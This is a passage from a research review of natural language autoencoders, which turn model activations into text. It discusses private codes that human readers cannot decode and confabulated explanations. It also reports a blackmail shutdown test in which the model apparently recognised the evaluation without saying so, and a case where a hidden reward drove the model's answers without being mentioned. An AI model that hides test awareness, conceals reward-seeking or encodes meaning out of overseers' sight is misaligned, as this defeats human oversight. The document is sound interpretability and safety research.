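Two other findings from this experiment are better evidence for some private convention. The reconstructor worked slightly better with substitute words suggested by its own verbalizer than with an outsider's paraphrase that changed as much of the wording (a difference of 0.073, p = 0.041). And about 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the way to an unrelated explanation, although a judge had accepted them as having the same meaning. Denamganaï found nothing in the text that would let a reader recognize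 these cases. An average over many explanations can therefore hide a few that depend heavily on their exact wording.

### Codes in a world with known facts

Testing whether a code consists of false claims requires knowing which claims are false, so Dingeto trained small language models on stories generated from templates. Each story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, chosen from lists of 8 to 20 words. Dingeto read each activation after the first three facts but before the last two, so the activation couldn't contain the activity or the ending. A second set of stories, about a marketplace, had the same structure with different lists and a less regular layout.

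As usual, the NLAs for these models started from correct descriptions of whole stories, and further training then selected explanations that gave better reconstructions. Dingeto checked whether each claim was true and whether it was grounded, meaning that replacing it with another word from the same list made the reconstruction measurably worse. A private code shows up as a claim that is grounded but false.

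In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and she would later juggle and find a bead. The explanation began "A story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror", and its reconstruction score was 0.94.

| Claim | Truth | Drop in score when changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | True, not grounded |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 | False, grounded |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 | False, grounded |
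| Will paint | Will juggle | 0.14 | False, grounded |
| Will find a shell | Will find a bead | 0.00 | False, not grounded |

The claim that mattered most was about painting, which the activation could not have contained. But the word "painting" can still carry information about something else. The choice among eight possible activities could carry up to 3 bits, enough to indicate which of eight groups a story belonged to. The reconstructor only has to learn which group the verbalizer tends to use each activity for.

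Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs, three with the first kind of story and two with the marketplace. In the coded positions, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims. The codes were not apparent from the average reconstruction scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.86.

Dingeto then ran a test like the one Jethani and colleagues had used, giving the same explanations to an independent reconstructor that had never seen the output of the verbalizer under test. In the coded positions, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at reading. Another reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions with the facts in a different order, gave nearly the same results. The codes were therefore private to the two models that had trained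 together.

The design of this experiment probably made codes more likely. The initial descriptions covered the whole story, so the verbalizer learned to name an activity and an ending that it had no information about. Words in those positions could therefore take on another use. The stories also differed in little except their five facts and some random filler sentences, so a reconstructor had few other clues. Warm-start summaries for ordinary NLAs also contain guesses about what comes next, but the verbalizer doesn't have to fill the same five positions every time.

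Some evidence of the same pattern outside the template stories comes from an NLA that Dingeto trained on a version of Pythia-160M, which had learned from ordinary text. Of the words that the explanations claimed were in the recent context, only 6% were there, but 48% were grounded at the most lenient threshold, and 29% and 15% at the stricter ones. Dingeto reports no test of these explanations with an independent reconstructor, so it is not certain that the extra grounding came from a private code. In the template stories, the codes disappeared when Dingeto changed the training of the target model itself.

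### Swapping readers between model families

The released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B come from different model families, so Denamganaï could ask whether each verbalizer's own reconstructor understood it better than an outsider did. The outsider can't simply reconstruct the activation, because the two models' activations differ in length. The test therefore compares texts. A reconstructor turns the explanation $z$ and several candidate descriptions $c$ of the conversation into vectors, and ranks the candidates by the similarity

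$$\cos\big(AR(z),\,AR(c)\big).$$

One candidate was true, and the others, up to eight, were copies of it with one or two claims changed. Each reconstructor's baseline is its score with an unrelated explanation, and its gain is how far the right explanation moves its score from that baseline towards a perfect score.

| Explanations from | Wording of the true candidate | Advantage of the NLA's own reconstructor | 95% interval |
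|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | −0.3 points | −7.4 to 6.8 |
| Qwen | Paraphrased | −5.3 points | −18.3 to 8.4 |
| Gemma | Original | 12.2 points | 4.5 to 19.9 |
| Gemma | Paraphrased | −18.0 points | −31.9 to −4.8 |

Qwen's reconstructor had no detectable advantage in reading Qwen's explanations. Gemma's had an advantage when the true candidate kept its original wording, so the Gemma models seem to share some convention that an outsider misses. But the advantage reversed when the true candidate was paraphrased, and Denamganaï could not explain the reversal. If the convention conveyed facts about the conversation, it should have helped with both wordings, so it may have more to do with how the candidates were phrased.

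The test can also miss a private code, as the relabelled sentences about dogs, cats, bread and taxes show. For a text about dogs, the relabelled verbalizer writes "about cats". A reconstructor that shares the code also applies it to the candidates, so it maps both the explanation and the candidate "about cats" to the activation for dogs and ranks that candidate highest. A reconstructor that uses plain English maps both to the activation for cats and ranks the same false candidate highest. Neither reconstructor has an advantage, although every explanation is false.

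Another result makes such a wholesale exchange very unlikely in the Qwen NLA. When the wrong candidates described other conversations, Gemma's reconstructor ranked the true candidate above them 81% of the time using Qwen's explanations. Qwen's own reconstructor did so 79% of the time. The explanations must therefore express the subject of the conversation in language that outsiders can read. This doesn't rule out a code that affects only a few specific claims.

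Another comparison, by Anurin, is closer to an ordinary reconstruction test. As Denamganaï summarizes it, one model's reconstructor could still use explanations written for another model, but with a loss equivalent to roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of that improvement may have come from the encoder and decoder adapting to each other. The loss could also partly reflect real differences between the target models, since a description that suits one model's activations may omit what matters in another's.

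### Why the results are compatible

Dingeto's codes and the reassuring results for released NLAs come from systems that use specific claims very differently. Reconstructing the template stories depends almost entirely on specific facts, whereas the gist accounts for most of the score on ordinary text. Dingeto's audit of the Qwen NLA detected grounding in only about 2% of specific claims. A claim has to be grounded to be part of a code, so a much smaller share of the released NLA's claims could form a code of this kind, even though many of them are false.

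Paraphrasing reveals a code that depends on particular words or phrases. But Dingeto's codes depended on which place, object or activity the explanation named, and a good paraphrase or French translation would keep those. "Mia is at the market, holding a mirror" is as false as the original sentence, and a reconstructor could decode it in the same way. So we would expect the small drops that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured whether the explanations were accurate or contained false claims that the reconstructor had learned to decode.

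An independent reader can catch such claims, provided that it reads them in the ordinary way. Recall that the report on whether a writer is sincere or sarcastic reduces the error by $v(2p-1)^2$ for a reconstructor that has adapted to it, and by $v(4p-3)$ for one that always believes it. Swapping the adapted reader for the believing one therefore costs

$$v(2p-1)^2 - v(4p-3) = 4v(1-p)^2.$$

| How often the report is correct ($p$) | Error removed by adapted reader | Error removed by believing reader | Cost of the swap |
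|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $v$ | $v$ | $0$ |
| 90% | $0.64v$ | $0.60v$ | $0.04v$ |
| 50% | $0$ | $-v$ | $v$ |
| 10% | $0.64v$ | $-2.60v$ | $3.24v$ |
| 0% | $v$ | $-3v$ | $4v$ |

A report that is always false would pass a paraphrase test but fail this one badly. However, the swap also lowers the score when the report is true or false at random and there is no code, because the original reconstructor has learned not to use the report, while one that takes the report as true is wrong half the time. In Dingeto's standard runs, the independent reconstructor scored 0.17 to 0.38 lower overall, and random guesses about activities and endings could account for part of that difference. The change in grounding is better evidence of a code, because a claim that the original reconstructor does not use is not grounded in the first place.

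Swapping in a second reader does not reduce reconstruction accuracy if it has learned the same convention as the first. A new reconstructor trained on the verbalizer's own explanations would also learn to reverse the false report, so its reconstructions would match the first reader's. Independence therefore depends on the second reader's training data, not on whether it is a separate network.

Reconstructors from different model families can also share conventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the style of the Claude-written summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, persisted throughout training. Meanings could persist in the same way. Suppose the summaries tended to call any informal text "amateur writing". Reconstructors trained on them would learn that "amateur" indicates an informal style, whichever model they were built from. Swapping one reconstructor for another would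 not reveal this convention, but a person reading the explanation would be misled about the writer.

Finally, both tests depend on a change in the reconstruction, so they can't detect a false claim that no reconstructor uses, such as the shell in Mia's story.

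## How can mostly false explanations reconstruct well?

A false claim can survive NLA training without being part of a private code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* provides the clearest evidence. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained one NLA in the ordinary way and deliberately started another with false claims.

### An NLA that learned from falsehoods

Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's released code and 20,000 documents to train both NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. For the ordinary one, Claude wrote the usual warm-start descriptions. For the other, Claude picked out the same kind of features but wrote related statements that were entirely false. For example, one text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, Latin American pictures sewn on burlap, and Claude's description traced them to fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The rest of the training was the same.

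To measure how much of the result was true, Zhang and Turner had both NLAs explain activations from 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored each claim against the text from 0 (false) to 1 (true). They told it to give partial credit generously and to skip claims it couldn't check.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the warmed-up reconstructor reads Claude's descriptions | 0.61 | 0.33 |
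| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true in the finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The final difference in FVE is too small to mean much, since a later NLA with the ordinary start reached only about 0.67, but the difference in truth is tenfold. Denamganaï points out that the study doesn't address whether a language model is a valid judge of such claims. That makes the absolute percentages uncertain, but the judge's mistakes seem unlikely to explain a tenfold gap between two sets of explanations it scored in the same way.

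Reinforcement learning moved the two truth rates towards each other. The NLA with the false start became slightly more truthful, while the ordinary one lost almost two thirds of its true claims.

In the first row, the reconstructor recovered a third of the variance (0.33) from descriptions that Claude had tried to make completely false. The verbalizer and reconstructor had not yet trained together, so they had no opportunity to develop a code.

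### Training removes useless text

Reinforcement learning can remove what the verbalizer learned during the warm start. In one control experiment, Zhang and Turner added the same sentence to all of Claude's descriptions: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to end every explanation with it, but the sentence had disappeared from all of them within 100 of the roughly 780 steps of reinforcement learning.

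In another experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. Carthage still appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps, but in only 0.6% after 200 steps and 0.2% at the end. None of those last mentions showed any affection for the city, and one referred to Carthage College.

Zhang and Turner's explanation is that these NLAs can write at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information. Replacing it with words that vary with the activation improves the reward. The fluency penalty discourages this, because omitting a sentence that the verbalizer had learned to write every time is a large departure from the warm start, but the gain in reconstruction evidently outweighed the penalty.

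Training therefore selects explanations for content that is useful to the reconstructor. The sentence about Carthage did not help with reconstruction. The claim about Portuguese fishing villages is false, but it still gives some information about the original text, because Claude would probably not have written it about a tax form.

### What the reconstructor can use

Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why starting with false explanations lowered the score so little. One is that a few true details account for most of the score. Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to make every statement false. The other is that the falsehoods follow a pattern, which the reconstructor can learn.

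There is a good deal of support for the importance of the last words:

- *Some observations about NLA explanations* describes tests on the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B. Its explanations nearly always have three parts, about the kind of document, the surrounding sentence and the final token. Removing the part about the final token raised the reconstruction error far more than removing the other two together.
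- Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.67.
- Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B to work from the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation at all. It reached 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions.

However, the last part of an explanation may not matter most for every activation. *NLA thought anchors*, a small study of when explanations contain the model's eventual answer, found that the first sentence mattered most for reconstruction.

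An example from Zhang and Turner also supports patterned falsehoods. Both NLAs described a text on strength training that breaks off after "exer". The one with the false start described it as a book on designing exercise programs for rehabilitation. The text isn't about a book, but the explanation mentions workouts and the upper and lower body, and correctly identifies "exer" as the final fragment. A reconstructor can use the individual words in a statement even when a judge scores the whole statement as false.

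Some falsehoods do make reconstruction worse. In the Gemma tests, replacing paragraphs with ones from a randomly chosen explanation consistently gave worse reconstructions than deleting them. Text about an unrelated subject misleads the reconstructor, so training penalizes it much more than a wrong detail about the right subject.

Suppose the subject of a text accounts for 70% of the variance in the activations, and the university where an event takes place accounts for the other 30%. There are 16 equally likely universities. An NLA always gets the subject right but picks the university at random. Its reconstructor learns to use the subject and ignore the university, which gives an FVE of 0.70. But a claim that combines the two, such as "a Korean-language event at Loyola", is true only if the university is right, so about 6% of such claims (one in 16) are true.

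### A real explanation, phrase by phrase

The example about Loyola comes from a real explanation. Bazzani and Mossing ran an ordinary NLA for Qwen3-8B on an announcement of a university event. The end of the announcement mentions Cornell gift cards for the winner and recognition for students who completed three years of Korean. It breaks off in a sentence saying that the Korean Language Program "would like to raise awareness of". These are some of the phrases in the explanation:

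| Phrase | Is it true of the text? | What it could tell the reconstructor |
|---|---|---|
| "Korean language" | Yes | The subject |
| "UC Berkeley" | No, the announcement points to Cornell | An American university |
| "Loyola Chicago" | No, and it conflicts with Berkeley | An American university |
| "Korean cultural lunch events" | The announcement mentions an event but no lunches | A campus event about Korea |
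| "Korean students from China" | Nothing in the announcement supports this | Students |
| "We hope this event raises awareness of" | The wording is invented, but the meaning is close | The purpose of the sentence |
| "the awareness of" | Almost, but the text has no "the" | The last words |

Nobody measured how much each phrase contributed to this reconstruction, so the last column is an interpretation. But the reconstructor could do well with this explanation even though both universities it names are wrong. Qwen3-8B computes the target activation at "of", near the end of an announcement about Korean classes at an American university, and the explanation conveys all of that.

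The mistakes are also more specific than they need to be. "An American university" would have been true and shorter. But the warm start trains a verbalizer to include specific examples, and the reconstruction reward does little to discourage them when they are guesses.

### Changing one claim at a time

If wrong details are harmless because the reconstructor ignores them, changing one should not affect the reconstruction. Dingeto tested this on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, whose explanations had an average score of 0.84. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims and replaced each with a false alternative, without changing the rest of the explanation. A claim counted as grounded if replacing it lowered the score by more than a set threshold.

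Only 2.1% of claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (95% interval 1.5% to 2.9%), compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. So for nearly all the specific claims, Dingeto could not detect that the reconstruction depended on them.

The result depends on careful editing. The language model that Dingeto used for the edits changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time. Another model did so only 68.4% of the time, mostly because it also rewrote neighbouring words, and its edits made about seven times as many claims look grounded. This fits the idea that the surrounding words matter more than the details.

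Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control, Dingeto added candidate topics to the explanations and ranked them by score. The activations were known to encode the right topic, but this method recovered it only 28% of the time. If the test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share of grounded claims would be 2.1/0.28, or about 7.5%, and about 15% at the most lenient threshold. These estimates are rough, since adding a topic isn't the same as changing a detail, but even at 15%, most of the specific claims would be ungrounded.

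Redundancy could also hide some of the reconstruction's dependence on a detail. If someone replaced "UC Berkeley" with the name of a hospital, "Loyola Chicago" would still indicate to the reconstructor that the text was about a university.

Many of the details may be missing from the activation. Dingeto fitted linear probes to the same activations and found that they recovered the gist about three times as well as specific facts (18% against 6%, after correcting for chance). For 316 false claims, Dingeto also projected activations onto Qwen's output vocabulary and checked whether the true word ranked among the top 50 candidates. It did for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA reads, and for 10.1% at a much later layer. A probe can miss information that isn't stored linearly, but these results suggest that the activation often lacks the information the verbalizer would need to get a detail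 right.

Choosing among several explanations doesn't help much either. When Dingeto had a judge choose the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

### Deleting one claim at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts, had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims it could check and judge whether they were true, and then deleted individual claims. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims.

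They also found that claims about themes were more often true than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA got the general subject right but named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details.

This second finding could explain the first. Suppose half the claims concern themes, of which 64% are true, and half concern details, of which 24% are true. Suppose also that deleting a theme always raises the error by 0.10 and deleting a detail by 0.01, whether or not the claim is true. Themes then make up 73% of the true claims but only 32% of the false ones, so deleting a true claim raises the error by 0.075 on average and deleting a false one by 0.039. True claims would appear to matter about twice as much, even though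 the increase in error depended only on how general a claim was. Ruling this out would require comparing true and false claims of the same kind.

Dingeto's results are consistent with this. Deleting "at Loyola Chicago" removes the information that the text is about a university, while changing it to "at DePaul" keeps that information. So deleting a claim can affect reconstruction even if changing its details doesn't.

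A check that doesn't involve the reconstructor was somewhat more encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim it made about the final token also appeared in its explanations of the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

### How much is false, and does training make it worse?

Lek, Xia and colleagues measured confabulation more widely in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both the source text and the explanation, and had it label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. In a separate test, the same model saw only the explanation and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. These are the results for four NLAs that Anthropic released:

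| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of tokens in those claims | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

An explanation can be mostly confabulated and still identify its text very well. One of the texts gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The Qwen explanation contains several guesses at the real name, including Kristopher Ellis, and all of them are wrong. But it shows that the text is giving somebody's real name, which is enough to recognize the continuation.

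Lek and colleagues then retrained NLAs for three models and followed them through training. As the FVE rose, so did an index of confabulation and writing defects, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, an open Swiss model. These correlations are easy to overinterpret, because any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, and because the index gives equal weight to relative increases in false claims and in bad writing. Most of the rise in the index comes from worse writing. Defects such as repetition and contradiction increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, ending at about 1.4 to 1.6, so they roughly doubled or more. The share of confabulated claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%, a relative increase of about a sixth.

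Useful information increased over the same period. Lek and colleagues asked the judge questions with two possible answers. After the warm start, reading the right explanation typically multiplied the probability the judge gave to the correct answer by 1.2 to 1.3 (0.19 to 0.29 nats). Later in training, the factor was 1.4 to 1.6. Explanations of similar texts with the opposite answer also became more misleading, which accounts for most of the growth in the measured separation between the two kinds of explanation.

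The studies disagree about whether false claims become more common during training:

| Study | Target models | What counts as false | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Three Claude models | Verifiably false claims about the text | Roughly flat |
| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | Checkable claims, with partial credit | Rose from 79% to 92% |
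| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Unsupported or contradicted claims, excluding predictions | Rose by up to 11 points |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B | Incorrect claims about the text, excluding predictions | Fell in the first 100 rounds |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models. The Claude NLAs have verbalizers built from more capable models, and they can write up to 500 tokens instead of 150. *Some observations about NLA explanations* also found the published Claude explanations much better than Gemma's, and suggests that a different training algorithm may have helped. Results also vary between training runs for the same target model. The same judge found 92.6% of claims confabulated in the released Qwen NLA but 83.7% in Lek and colleagues' own version.

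How many claims count as false also depends on the definition. Lek and colleagues call an invented detail "unsupported" if the text neither confirms nor rules it out, but such a detail might not count as verifiably false. NLA explanations also contain many guesses about what comes next, which Bazzani and Mossing put in a separate category. Zhang and Turner gave their judge only the text up to the cut and no separate category for these guesses, so it might have marked some as false. This could help explain why the two studies' results point in opposite directions, even though both used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

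The mix of claims can also change. With the truth rates for the Opus 4.6 NLA, an explanation that was half themes and half details would be 44% true. If training reduced the share of themes to a quarter, the figure would fall to 34%, even though neither kind had become less accurate. Scoring the same checkpoints with all the judges, and reporting themes and details separately, would show how much each factor contributes.

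If reconstruction selected strongly for truth, we would expect explanations to become steadily truer, but none of the studies shows this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought training might reduce confabulation because true claims matter more for reconstruction, but they didn't observe a reduction. Bazzani and Mossing's early gains in truth are the best evidence for such selection, but they came when all their other scores were rising sharply.

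### False of the text, but perhaps not of the activation

All these judges compared explanations with the input text, so their percentages measure how accurate the explanations are about that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their results don't extend to claims about the model's thinking, and Lek and colleagues excluded claims about hidden computation.

A claim can be false of the text but reflect something in the activation. A mention of a rabbit would do so in an explanation of the activation at the end of the couplet's first line. Qwen3-8B might also have represented the Korean-language event as taking place at Berkeley, in which case the false claim would reveal the model's mistake. But comparing the claim with the announcement can't show whether the model made that mistake or the verbalizer guessed.

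The opposite error is also possible, because a judge will mark a correct detail as true even if the verbalizer inferred it rather than reading it from the activation. An NLA 92% of whose claims were false about the text could therefore be more or less accurate about the activation than that figure suggests. These studies give no error rate for claims about a model's hidden aims.

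## Does changing the model's state show that an explanation is true?

Researchers can test a claim about what a model does with a state, which rereading the prompt cannot do, by changing the state and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This test can catch an explanation that reconstructs the state well but is wrong about the model's processing, although an explanation can also pass for the wrong reasons.

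### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can identify a state without correctly describing what it does. They imagine an explanation with two clauses. One identifies the state by the vocabulary that activates it, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The other describes its purpose, supposedly to make bad news sound gentler. If the reconstructor can produce the right activation from the vocabulary alone, deleting the second clause doesn't change the score. An explanation that gives a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, could then score just as well.

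The argument is harder to make when the clause about purpose does affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the clause improves the score because of where it moves the vector, not because it is true. But suppose that deciding to soften bad news and quoting somebody's apology produce activations that differ along one direction. A reconstructor that reads ordinary English would do better with the right clause than with the wrong one, so even on their account, the score would help to tell these two states apart.

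The score still wouldn't establish the purpose. If the model mostly softens bad news in customer-service replies, the explanation "this is a customer-service reply" could produce nearly the same reconstruction. A better score also wouldn't show that later layers use this direction to choose gentler words.

Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion experiments on Opus 4.6 the same way. False claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right activation.

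### Replacing Texas with California

Šekrst and Geld take their benchmark for a better test from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorized the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model, which imitates Haiku but uses 30 million features that are easier to interpret than its neurons. They then drew a graph of how these features influenced each other on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model seemed to use some shortcut reasoning alongside these two steps.

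The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the features' strengths inside Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento".

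If Haiku had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced Sacramento. The researchers had also labelled the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the result. A reconstruction score does not provide this kind of check. In Šekrst and Geld's simplified example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas and get the same score, but only the first suggests how Texas leads to the answer.

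This test has limits too:

- The features still come from the replacement model, although the answer comes from Haiku.
- The method guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the effects on Haiku's output.
- The graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.
- The swap doesn't fully settle what the "Texas" features represent. Features for "places governed from Austin" would pass it too, and only a different question about Texas could tell the two apart.

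### Steering with an edited explanation

An NLA makes interventions easier to set up, because someone can edit the explanation and let the reconstructor work out the change to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about the carrot:

1. They took the explanation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a difference vector $\Delta$.
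3. They added this vector to the real activation $h$ at the line break, at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}.$$

At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of about 50%. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

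This experiment can detect something that the reconstruction score can't. Take again the report on whether a writer is sincere ($t=+1$) or sarcastic ($t=-1$), which is correct with probability $p$. The reconstructor's best guess along the feature's direction is $\sqrt{v}\,(2p-1)\,t$, so changing "sincere" to "sarcastic" moves the guess by

$$-2\sqrt{v}\,(2p-1).$$

The edit moves the guess by $-1.6\sqrt v$, towards sarcasm, if the report is right nine times in ten, and by $+1.6\sqrt v$, towards sincerity, if it is wrong nine times in ten. The two reports have the same score, but editing them would steer the model in opposite directions. So an edit to "mouse" that makes the model write about a mouse is good evidence that the reconstructor gives the word its ordinary meaning.

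A successful edit is much weaker evidence that the original explanation was true. Suppose a verbalizer wrongly describes a text about dogs as being about cats, and someone changes "cats" to "bread" in the explanation. If the reconstructor interprets words in their ordinary sense, the difference between the two reconstructions still points from cats towards bread. Adding that difference to the activation could make the model write about bread even if the activation never represented cats.

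The formula also uses a hand-set length for the change. This means an edit that hardly affected the reconstruction can produce as large a change as one that affected it a great deal. Anything the two versions have in common largely cancels out in the subtraction, so the experiment doesn't support the invented header "Foolish poetry!" or the white jacket, which appear in both.

Other evidence suggests that the model had planned to write "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had already found features for "rabbit" at the same line break in Haiku 3.5. Steering with such features changed the final word only when they steered at that token.

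Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited explanation. With an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan, this consistently made Haiku 3.5 write "mouse". It had no effect on Opus 4.6, possibly because the plan matters more at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or isn't reconstructed accurately enough.

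### From reward to penalty

The edit to "mouse" might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried an edit that didn't name the answer it was meant to produce. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula in its system prompt that gave a reward for even numbers. Opus always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

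The explanations mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of the activation at the end of the formula, averaged the resulting difference vectors, and added the average at that token. They repeated this ten times with new explanations. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures Opus's "latent belief about the situation", which influences its choice of number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but don't think the experiment shows that the state is a belief. Opus might respond to the vector as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers carry a penalty. The state could also be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, since the vector could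 have the same effect in each case.

Another, simpler possibility is that the vector erased the model's information about the reward. Opus gives odd numbers when it has no such information, so this would also produce more odd numbers. A random vector controls for general disruption, but not for this. A better test would ask for any whole number. If the model thought even numbers were penalised, it should then favour odd ones, but if it had lost the information, it should answer as it does without the formula.

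The setup is also fragile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Opus's choice between odd and even depends on small details of the prompt and the numerical computation, and that the result doesn't seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld propose using the same procedure as a routine check on descriptions of purpose. If editing a clause about purpose doesn't change the reconstruction, users should mark the clause as unverified. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the edited clause predicts. This is sensible, but many claims might fail the first step. In Dingeto's audit of the Qwen NLA, changing a specific detail had a detectable effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of claims.

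### Does the model believe it is being tested?

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognizes them and behaves better than it otherwise would. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, it declined to blackmail him and never mentioned being tested, but an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

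Nobody can directly observe whether Opus believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower that belief and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus's responses and had a language model look for signs of evaluation awareness in the explanations for those tokens. A transcript was flagged if at least one explanation showed such signs. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

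| What the researchers changed | What happened to the share of flagged transcripts | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use | It was above 5% on 10 evaluations, and 4% (2 of 50) in a sample of coding sessions | Evaluations have recognizable formats |
| Added or subtracted a vector for "being tested" | It rose or fell as predicted on all six evaluations | The vector itself carries the idea of testing |
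| Made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic | It was equal or lower on all 11, though several differences were within noise | The new wording removes signs of an exam |

On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, Opus never said that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect awareness that a model doesn't express, but they don't treat the percentages as measures of how strongly Opus believes it is being tested. If the grader wrongly and independently flagged one explanation in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 explanations each, because $1-0.999^{50}\approx 0.049$. At one in 100, it would flag about 39%.

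The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Opus mentioned the test, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom fell on those mentions. Even the explanations of tokens near the mentions didn't refer to the test.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluations and ordinary use, but they object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way to all three changes. The coding sessions support their caution, because both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. The NLA may have picked up the topic of testing rather than a belief about being tested.

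The steering result shows that the NLA can detect the idea of testing, but not that Opus normally believes it is being tested. The researchers kept the evaluation prompts the same and added a vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. They made the vector by comparing activations for a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing with those for a similar prompt without that statement. A verbalizer could report this added idea correctly even if its explanations of unaltered activations were guesses based on the format.

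### Can several explanations pass the same test?

Research on other interpretability methods has found that many incompatible explanations can pass the same causal test. Šekrst and Geld are too optimistic when they write that an intervention would distinguish "at once" between true, missing and false accounts of a state's purpose, as their own objections to the reward experiment show.

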